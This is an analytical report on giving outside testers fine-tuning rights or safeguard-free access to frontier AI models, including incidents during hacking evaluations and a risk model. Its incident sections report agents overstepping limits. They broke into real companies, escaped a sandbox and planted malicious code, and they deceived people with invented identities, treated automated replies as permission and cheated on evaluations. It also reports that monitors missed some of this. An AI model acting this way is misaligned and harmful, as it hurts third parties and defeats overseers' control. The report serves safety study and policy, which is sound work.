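A developer that lets a tester fine-tune a protected model cannot easily justify withholding a helpful-only version on security grounds, because the tester could use fine-tuning to produce something close to it. The only good justification is that the developer can inspect each training job and stop those that would remove refusals, but this depends on how well such inspections work.

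The opposite policy, supplying a helpful-only model but refusing fine-tuning, is easier to defend because it avoids the extra datasets and altered copies, as well as the chance that the model gains new skills. OpenAI's published arrangements seem to follow this policy, since they include helpful-only models but don't mention fine-tuning rights.

Still, the gpt-oss results suggest that refusing fine-tuning access may add little security once a tester has the helpful-only version. Refusing also prevents the tester from measuring what an attacker could do by retraining the model. Charnock and colleagues say fine-tuning access is especially valuable for models that users can modify, either because the weights are public or because the developer sells fine-tuning. For a closed model that nobody outside the developer can retrain, the main reason to give testers this access is the risk that someone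 steals the weights.

### Can software screen the training jobs?

Scanning the uploaded file for harmful material, the obvious way to inspect a training job, misses attacks in which each example looks harmless by itself. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (October 2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini tested a more thorough method. They gave an AI agent the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned copy, and asked it to investigate and score the job's risk from 0 to 10.

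The agent ran over 1,400 audits, with different sets of tools, on eight types of attack and five harmless jobs. With its full set of tools, it audited each of the 13 jobs 20 times. It caught 56.2% of the attacks and raised false alarms in 1% of its audits of harmless jobs. It caught every type of attack at least once.

The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits, with five harmless jobs audited 20 times each. The agent would have caught only 6.2% of the attacks with a threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm. Five jobs are also too few to represent everything that businesses might upload. Some of the harmless jobs had weakened the model's safeguards by accident, so a high score wasn't always a mistake.

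Even so, this kind of screening could be useful for customers. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 training jobs are malicious. At the study's rates, the agent would flag about 56 of them, along with 999 harmless ones. Only about one in 19 flagged jobs would be malicious, but staff would have about 1,055 jobs to check instead of 100,000. The agent would miss the other 44 malicious jobs. Egler and colleagues say the detector needs more work before a developer could rely on it.

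The agent suits testers much less well. Egler and colleagues assume that the original model is harmless, and they tell the agent to treat a loss of refusals as a sign of danger. A tester may be removing refusals on purpose, with the developer's permission, and the agent would then flag a legitimate job. If the tester starts from a helpful-only model, it answers dangerous questions both before and after fine-tuning, so the agent can learn very little by comparing refusals.

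The auditing agent may also refuse to process the tester's data. Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on the more powerful Claude Opus 4 made it refuse content about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A developer that wanted to screen a biosecurity team's data automatically might need to lift the safeguards on its auditing agent as well.

The developer therefore has to rely mainly on vetting whoever uploads the data. Someone can still check the file before training starts, whereas the logs of a live test only record what has already happened. Reading 3,000 examples at a minute each would take 50 hours. A reviewer with the right expertise could spot hacking exercises in a file supposedly about virology, but a dishonest biologist's questions would look much like an honest one's. The developer would also see all of the tester's data, which some testers want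 to keep private.

### Letting the developer do the training

A developer can avoid handing over fine-tuning rights by doing the training itself, either to the tester's instructions or to its own design.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the data | Who runs the training | What the outsider takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning interface | Tester | Tester, on the developer's servers | That the service trains the model properly |
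| Training to order | Tester | Developer's staff | That the staff followed the instructions and made a real effort |
| Review of the method | Developer | Developer's staff | Most of the experiment, unless the reviewer can also test the result |

With training to order, the tester sends the data and instructions to the developer's engineers, who run the job and can question anything odd. Someone who steals the tester's login can't start new training. The developer can let the tester query the fine-tuned model or release only its scores.

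The drawback is that this process is slow. Fine-tuning usually takes several attempts because the first choice of data or settings is rarely the best. If each round takes the engineers two days, ten rounds would use up all 20 working days. If the altered model then does badly, the tester may not know whether it lacks the ability or the engineers stopped too early.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI ran the fine-tuning itself and had outsiders review it. It said that equipment and skills were scarce outside the large developers, and that outsiders doing their own fine-tuning would probably not have learned much about the worst case. These reasons concern cost and competence rather than security, which would have been a weak reason anyway because OpenAI was about to let everyone download the weights.

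OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang as the reviewers. They received an early draft of the research paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. METR (2025) adds that OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was wise.

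The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as most urgent. It added training data on finding errors in laboratory protocols and created a new test from protocols that aren't available online. It also separated refusals from wrong answers in its results. METR notes that an earlier version of one protocol test had overestimated the models' performance, and that OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models.

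OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. One was to stop using that protocol test when deciding whether the model was dangerous, because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping the test would leave a major gap. Another was to let the model, in every evaluation, make several attempts at each task and pick the best. OpenAI thought this would add little.

These were real improvements, and METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations fully carried out. But METR couldn't check the most important judgement. OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance for rating a model's biological abilities "High", but it didn't tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. METR could therefore comment on how OpenAI measured the model but not on whether the results were close to those thresholds.

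The reviewers also saw little of the final experiment. The transcripts that OpenAI first gave them came from a different model, a fine-tuned o4-mini. METR later relied on OpenAI's published paper to judge most of the changes. A reviewer in that position can spot a bad method, but can't confirm that the engineers used the data they described or rule out that a better team would have got better performance from the model. METR also had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval, and removed a comparison with the earlier draft because OpenAI considered the draft confidential.

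SecureBio was better informed because it also tested a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss. It found that the model generally did better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, but was less reliable than o3. Combining review with testing seems more useful than review alone, because the developer keeps control of the training and an outsider can check the result. However, the outsider then needs access to a very dangerous version of the model.

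Anyone who doubts the gpt-oss results and has enough money can now repeat the experiment on the public weights. Nobody outside the developer could do that with a closed model, so readers would have to take more of a review on trust.

### What customers can still fine-tune

A tester's right to fine-tune adds less risk if any customer can buy the same service. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it shut out those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

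Even those customers seem to be limited to older models. One user wrote in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, that only versions of GPT-4.1 were available for supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. That is one customer's account, but it suggests that nobody can buy fine-tuning access to GPT-6 Astra.

What other developers offer is less clear. The software company Tessl says businesses can still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through Google's and Amazon's cloud services, but it doesn't say which versions. The Claude model Anthropic opened to fine-tuning on Amazon's service in 2024 was Claude 3 Haiku, a small one. If customers can't fine-tune newer, stronger models either, a tester who could would have access that no customer has.

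OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning therefore strengthens the objection to giving testers fine-tuning rights. While OpenAI sold fine-tuning widely, an attacker could open an account instead of stealing a tester's login, but soon a tester's login may be one of the few ways to fine-tune its models. The withdrawal also makes the tests somewhat less necessary, because attackers will no longer be able to retrain OpenAI's models through a commercial service, though they could still retrain a model if they stole its weights.

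## Accidents during outside tests with safeguards off

A model can do damage during an outside test even if nobody leaks it or intends harm. Testers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it tools and telling it to break into a simulated network. If the simulation has a working internet connection, the model may attack a real company instead. This happened several times in 2026, often with the model's filters off.

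The risk of accidents comes from tests in which the model acts by itself. A biologist who only asks a safeguard-free model questions doesn't run this risk, because the model can only answer.

### Irregular's test environments

Four developers have reported accidents in test environments built by Irregular, the security firm that also tested Astra. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. It grouped them into three incidents because four of the runs hit the same organisation.

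The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find secret information hidden on another machine. Anthropic's instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access. Claude actually had internet access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither noticed.

Anthropic had turned off its filters and its usual monitoring for misuse. The models still had their safety training, so they weren't helpful-only versions. Anthropic later tested the cyber filters it uses on Claude Fable 5 and found that they would have blocked all three incidents.

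Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos used login details from that system to get into the company's database. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

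The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when news of a break-in by OpenAI's models prompted it to look. It managed to reach two of the three organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic's search also missed a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The company found it in August, along with other runs that had internet access, while gathering transcripts for an independent review by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

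On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular about the first three incidents. Two days later, Irregular notified OpenAI that its models had been involved in a similar incident. Meta's case became public in early August, and Google confirmed its own in September, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Irregular had set up the environment in every case.

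| Developer | Safeguards | What its models did | How the developer found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Filters off, safety training on | Broke into real systems in four incidents | Its own search of past runs |
| OpenAI | Reduced | Exploited a real website and used login details for it | Irregular told it |
| Meta | Unclear | Broke into one company | Irregular told it |
| Google | Unclear | Entered three companies' systems | Irregular told it |

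Meta said its model had exploited a weakness in a third-party service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said the model also changed the company's internal systems. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how Meta authorises reduced guardrails during testing, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that some safeguards were off.

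Google's models reportedly took no information. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google thought it didn't need to announce the break-ins because its safety checks had worked and Gemini had stopped itself each time. But Gemini had already entered the three companies' systems, and the public learned of this from a newspaper about four months later. Other developers may also have chosen not to announce incidents that no journalist has uncovered.

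The number of victims is uncertain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that models from several customers attacked the same real domain, so two developers may have reported break-ins at the same organisation.

Irregular also says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. But testing a model before release takes thousands of runs. If the rate were 1 in 10,000 and runs were independent, 5,000 runs would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one incident. Incidents tend to cluster, as the four Opus 4.7 runs did, so the risk would be lower for most evaluations and much higher for a badly configured one.

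The statement omits much of what an outsider would need to check it. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that the statement gives no total number of incidents, and the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects in the same article that it gives no dates. Irregular calls the disclosures a single underlying issue that began with one test scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios.

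### Faulty set-up or faulty model?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had been told it was offline. It has since changed its view and now says that the models explained away evidence that their targets were real and were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

Its strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and it stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. In a simulated capture-the-flag test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

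Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the models wrote that they were in a simulation, which was true this time. Even so, a tester can't count on a model's safety training to make up for a badly sealed environment. Better instructions would help, and Anthropic admits it never told Claude which systems it was allowed to attack.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's accident happened in an environment it had set up itself. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in July, using seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had also given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

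In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3%).

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

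AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system through their general security monitoring, and they stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

The test set-up contributed to the misbehavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. OpenAI also says the prompt listed several systems as off limits without explaining how the agents could use the internet.

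This weakens part of the case for leaving such tests to governments. Security clearances and the threat of prison discourage officials from leaking or misusing a model, but they do nothing to stop an agent with an open internet connection and a hard task from causing an accident. AISI did respond quickly and publish a detailed report, which is more than Irregular has done.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

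The best-known incident that month was an attack on Hugging Face, which disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own internal test of hacking ability, as Lawfare recounts. The test involved no outside tester, and its agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model.

OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity and put its models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then reached the systems that run Hugging Face's service. At Irregular, the models being tested went through a connection that somebody had left open by mistake.

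Keeping a test in-house therefore doesn't remove the danger. The problem here was the sandbox, so moving outside evaluators into the developer's offices wouldn't have helped.

### Are outside tests more dangerous than inside ones?

Nobody has published comparable accident rates for the two. AISI's agents misbehaved in about 8% of runs, while Anthropic's first search found break-ins in about 0.004% of runs. But every AISI run had internet access by design, and many of the runs Anthropic searched presumably had none. The models and tasks also differed.

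In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga estimates that AI agents have taken unauthorised actions more than 80 times in training or testing. Four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October. Even if his tally is right, we would need the number of runs of each kind of testing to tell which kind is safer.

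Anthropic's records come closest to a comparison of outside and internal testing within one company. All four of its break-ins happened in environments built by Irregular. Its wider search also covered internal tests and training, and found nothing of similar severity. Anthropic did find configuration mistakes in its internal sandboxes, and models had used some of them, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

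This is some evidence that Anthropic contained its own tests better. It had spent the spring strengthening its internal security, and it admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those involving third parties. But the 481 million transcripts include many tasks in which the model wasn't asked to attack anything, so the absence of other break-ins is weaker evidence than the size of the search suggests.

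Inside and outside testing also overlap. Irregular built the environments, but Anthropic wrote the instructions, regularly ran these tests before releasing its models, and had transcripts it could have checked sooner. If a developer stopped sharing its models with outside testers but kept buying their test environments, the same accident could happen again.

The record supports one part of the developers' objection, that a mistake at a shared firm can affect several companies at once. Irregular's mistakes affected models from four developers, while OpenAI's failed sandbox affected only its own models. Developers could reduce this danger by checking each environment themselves before connecting a model to it. The record doesn't show that outside testers are generally more careless than developers.

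### What changed afterwards

Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. By 31 August it had resumed internal and external evaluations and set new rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment must have no internet access, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation.

Testers must also:

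- check that the challenge can be solved, because models look for other routes when it can't
- tell the model exactly which targets and actions are allowed
- monitor each run as it happens and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic says it follows the same rules. It has also built a filter that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, blocks them and alerts a person. In its tests, this live monitoring reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning.

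AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. It is also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour. Irregular says it disabled the affected evaluation, expanded manual review and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It has promised a white paper on good practice but gave no publication date in its August statement.

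*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) issued in October, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, including outside testers. Under these practices, organisations should preserve evidence, strengthen containment before they resume a test, and notify the government and anyone affected. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes.

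A contract could make some of this binding. Irregular wants testers and developers to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts. The contract could also require the tester to keep records of past runs and let the developer search them. Anthropic found the January break-in about seven months after it happened, and could do so only because the transcripts still existed.

Deleting transcripts after a test to guard against theft would make such a search impossible. One compromise would be to delete the model's answers but keep a record of which outside addresses the test machines contacted. Anthropic's wider search began by looking for signs of such contact. The record could show that a model had reached a real system, but investigators would know much less about what it did there.

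### Whether testers can afford better containment

Some of the new demands, such as blocking internet access by default and writing clearer instructions, are inexpensive because testers don't have to hire anyone to meet them. Monitoring is harder, because the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took 10 to 34 hours of active work, and someone has to be available throughout, including at night, to respond to an alarm.

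Testers also work to short deadlines. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and a 34-hour run takes up about half of a 72-hour window. It also says existing monitoring tools flag most of the hacking that a model is supposed to do in these tests, so staff would have to sort through many false alarms or build better tools.

Irregular and AISI describe the work they have added but not what it costs, so it's hard to say which testers could afford it. Large developers have more to spend. In the spring, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, far more people than a small non-profit employs. AISI had its own security team but still lacked monitoring designed for the test. A small tester probably couldn't meet Anthropic's monitoring rule for long hacking tests without help.

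The developer could help by supplying a sealed environment and running its own live monitor on the tester's runs, since the model is already on its servers. The tester would then have to let the developer see more of the test. If developers instead leave testers to pay for everything themselves, small organisations may give up this kind of work, and more developers would depend on the same few firms.

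## How the objection changes as models become more capable

A more capable model can do more harm if someone leaks or misuses its safeguard-free variant, which seems a good reason to share that variant with fewer testers. But the model can also do more harm if the developer releases it without noticing a danger.

### A simple comparison

Four quantities matter when a developer decides whether to give an outside tester access:

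- *d*, the chance that the tester finds a danger the developer missed
- *B*, the harm that this discovery avoids
- *q*, the added chance of a leak
- *L*, the harm a leak would do beyond what attackers could do anyway.

Access is worth granting when *d* × *B* is greater than *q* × *L*. The figures below are only illustrations, since nobody has measured any of these four quantities.

If *d* is 2% and *q* is 1%, granting access is worthwhile as long as *L* is less than twice *B*. If *q* rises to 4%, *L* has to be less than half of *B*.

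Suppose *B* is 100 and *L* is 150, with *q* at 1%. The expected benefit is 2 and the expected loss is 1.5, so the developer should grant access. If the next model is ten times as dangerous, and *B* and *L* both rise tenfold, the expected benefit is 20 and the expected loss is 15. The developer should still grant access, but refusing it would now give up a net benefit of 5 instead of 0.5. Stronger models strengthen the objection only if *L* grows faster than *B*, or *q* grows faster than *d*.

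A developer should make this comparison separately for each tester and each permission. If a tester could find most dangers with the ordinary model, *d* is only the extra chance of finding a danger that the safeguard-free variant provides. A fifth team that repeats the work of four others might have a *d* of 0.5%. If *q* is 1%, giving that team access is worthwhile only if *L* is less than half of *B*.

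The comparison leaves out harm from accidents during testing, and the possibility that a discovery prevents no harm because the developer ignores it. Giving extra weight to catastrophes, as some people would, doesn't clearly favour either side, because a missed danger can also end in catastrophe.

### What Astra can do without safeguards

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

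OpenAI tested Astra's ability to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. Its experts gave Astra the source code and standard research tools, then supervised without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. It found a way to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

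Irregular's results were less dramatic. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a main test that uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved far more of the test's challenges than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and didn't break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI hasn't named its own targets, so outsiders can't tell whether Irregular's were harder.

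AISI published a more striking result in December, using a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and deliberately didn't plant a route in. The models started without login details and had to take control of the company's research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it was able to finish, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

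GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had spent five months on the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one of Windows' main defences was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. But AISI gave the models no human help, which could have improved their results.

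Astra's progress was much smaller in biology. These scores come from OpenAI's account of its own tests and those by Irregular and SecureBio:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking real software and hardware (Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Multi-stage attacks solved at least once (Irregular) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Breaking software of the kind that contains AI agents (OpenAI) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
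| Knowledge of human pathogens (SecureBio) | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Evading DNA-order screening, helpful-only versions (SecureBio) | 0.726 | 0.728 |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble (OpenAI) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Rebuilding biological AI tools from published papers, share of original performance (SecureBio) | 69% | 83% |

A leaked safeguard-free Astra would therefore be much more useful to a hacker than a leaked GPT-5.6 Sol, but not much more useful for most of the biology in these tests. The last row is an exception. Astra's helpful-only version also gave the first answer to earn full marks on SecureBio's screening test, although SecureBio's experts doubted that the method would work well in practice.

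This matters because developers can lift safeguards one subject at a time. OpenAI calls the version it gave SecureBio "bio-railfree", which suggests it removed only the biology refusals. If so, Astra's Critical rating is a good reason to be stricter about who gets the version that helps with hacking, but not to turn biologists away.

### Whether outside testers find more in stronger models

AISI's other test of Astra shows how outside testers can find something the developer's own tests miss. OpenAI had built traps to see whether its models would attack the security systems around a test instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date".

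AISI tested how often the models would attack software outside the scope of their task, in a simulation with the cyber filters off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. In these supply-chain attacks, the model put malicious code into software that other people would install. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

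AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's and AISI's tests measured different behaviour, so both sets of results can be right. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's results would have expected Astra to stay within its limits more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in AISI's test it was less reliable. The filters had to be off because they are meant to block this kind of activity.

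This is good evidence that *d* is above zero for a very capable model. It is weaker evidence about how large *d* is, because OpenAI may have seen similar behaviour itself, and Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. It also provides little evidence about *L*, since it measures what Astra does without being asked rather than how much it would help a criminal.

*d* may also rise with capability because developers' own tests become too easy. OpenAI has retired two of its hacking tests for this reason. Astra scored 100% on a public replacement, ExploitBench, even at its lowest reasoning setting, though OpenAI thinks some of the flaws may have been in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled. The developer then learns more from a harder test built by outsiders, such as Zero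 Energy, than from another perfect score.

But developers are also improving their tests. OpenAI wrote a new version of ExploitBench that uses only recent flaws, and brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity experts to help prepare for more dangerous biological abilities. Stronger models also make outside tests harder to interpret. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. It isn't clear whether *d* is rising or falling overall.

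Outside testing can also help people other than the developer. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical when AISI published the Zero Energy results, so it learned little from them. But the results led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to tell organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. *B* should include the attacks that such warnings prevent.

### Better safeguards make the unprotected version more valuable

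A criminal can already try to get help from the public model, so *L* counts only what the safeguard-free variant would add. The variant adds little if the public model's safeguards are weak, but as they improve, a thief gains more by stealing a tester's login.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests give an idea of the change. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of prompts designed to trick it into helping with hacking, and Astra refused 91.5%. If the models never refused, a user would get about 2.4 times as many answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and about 12 times as many from Astra.

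Attackers can retry a request that fails. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten would almost always succeed on GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 59% of the time on Astra. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and OpenAI might ban the account before the tenth. The public product also has filters, which should make the gap wider than it is in these figures.

So *L* can rise from one model to the next, even if both models have the same underlying abilities, because the developer has protected the newer one better. This supports the developers' objection. It also makes testing the safeguards themselves more important, but testers can do most of that on the protected version.

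The gap is smaller if many customers can use a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of customers. As it extends access to more defenders through its Daybreak programme, the testers' logins will matter less to a thief who wants help with hacking. This doesn't apply to biology unless OpenAI also gives customers a version without the biology safeguards.

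### Better-resourced thieves

A more capable model is also worth more effort to steal. RAND, an American research organisation, offered a way to think about this in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It described five security levels, each defined by the strongest attackers that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
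| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Anthropic's own account of what its protections can stop puts it at roughly level 3, or slightly below because the account excludes sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels to recommend stronger security for more dangerous models, but those recommendations don't show that it meets the levels. OpenAI says it encrypts stored copies of Astra, restricts who can reach them and monitors all use of the model with tools. These measures are sensible, but the list doesn't show how powerful an attacker they would stop.

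A non-profit with four biologists could not defend itself against 100 professionals who can spend a year on an attack. But RAND's security levels are for protecting model weights, and a tester who only sends queries doesn't have the weights.

Remote access could still attract state-sponsored thieves. A state might want only a few working attacks on a rival's software, and a tester's login or transcripts could provide those with less effort than stealing the model. Hurel and colleagues include state-sponsored attackers among the dangers of outside testing and say that the field has mapped such dangers poorly.

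AI may also help weaker attackers do what once required a larger team. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. He also warns that the Zero Energy result doesn't prove AI can reliably beat every well-defended organisation, or that it could avoid a capable security team. Mathur quotes AISI's similar warning that attackers still have to get past the safeguards and monitoring on the most capable models.

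If Haigh is right, *q* is rising for everyone who has access, including customers and the developer's own staff. A developer that approved a tester's security in 2025 should check it again. Some of the NCSC's advice, such as using passkeys and taking unnecessary systems offline, takes a small tester little effort. Fixing software flaws within hours instead of days is harder for an organisation without its own security staff.

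Nobody knows whether *q* has risen from 1% to 4%, or whether it was ever as high as 1%. But capability alone doesn't determine *q*, because a developer can keep it down by shortening access, supplying the tester's laptops and keeping transcripts on its own servers.

### How long a leak matters

A leaked safeguard-free variant loses most of its value to criminals once they can download an equally good open-weight model and train away its refusals.

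Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The paper used 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, and a smaller number of simulated networks. One of these networks requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

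CAISI compared overall ability instead of hacking and got a similar answer for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Compared on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
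| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |

Astra went on sale on 3 September 2026. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should match its hacking ability between early January and early April 2027. Haigh uses a gap of four to six months and says only that this will probably happen during 2027.

Open-weight models could take longer to catch up. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether they will repeat the large jumps that closed models made from April 2026 onwards. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, it also trailed the leading American models in hacking. But Chinese developers are still improving quickly. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*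 (2026).

If a leak did the same harm each month until open-weight models caught up, cutting the gap from eight months to four would halve *L*. This is the best reason to think the objection may be getting weaker. A shorter gap counteracts the effect of better safeguards, because criminals who can download a good open-weight model don't need to get past anyone's safeguards.

But a leak probably does more harm the earlier it happens. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. A leak in the first week takes away nearly all of that time, and the loss shrinks to almost nothing by the last week. A leak during testing before release would do the most harm, because most defenders wouldn't have the model yet.

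A lot can also happen in a few months. The outsiders who gained access to Mythos kept it for about two weeks. In that time, a single agent working at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed could compromise 21 networks like Zero Energy, one after another, for about $3,500. Real networks have people defending them, so the true number would be lower, but a thief could run many agents at once.

AISI measured only hacking and cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. The same gap would matter more in biology, because software companies can fix a flaw after an attack but nobody can undo an outbreak. If a leaked model helped one group start a serious outbreak in its first month, the fact that everyone else could get similar help three months later would not reduce the harm.

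The gap gives developers a reason to worry less about older models. Access to Claude Opus 4.5 without its cyber safeguards would now give an attacker little, since GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, performs about as well on AISI's tests. Outside researchers who want to study how safeguards fail, or to practise their methods, could often use a model of that age. They would still need access to the newest model to test its capabilities.

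### Three ways to set the rules

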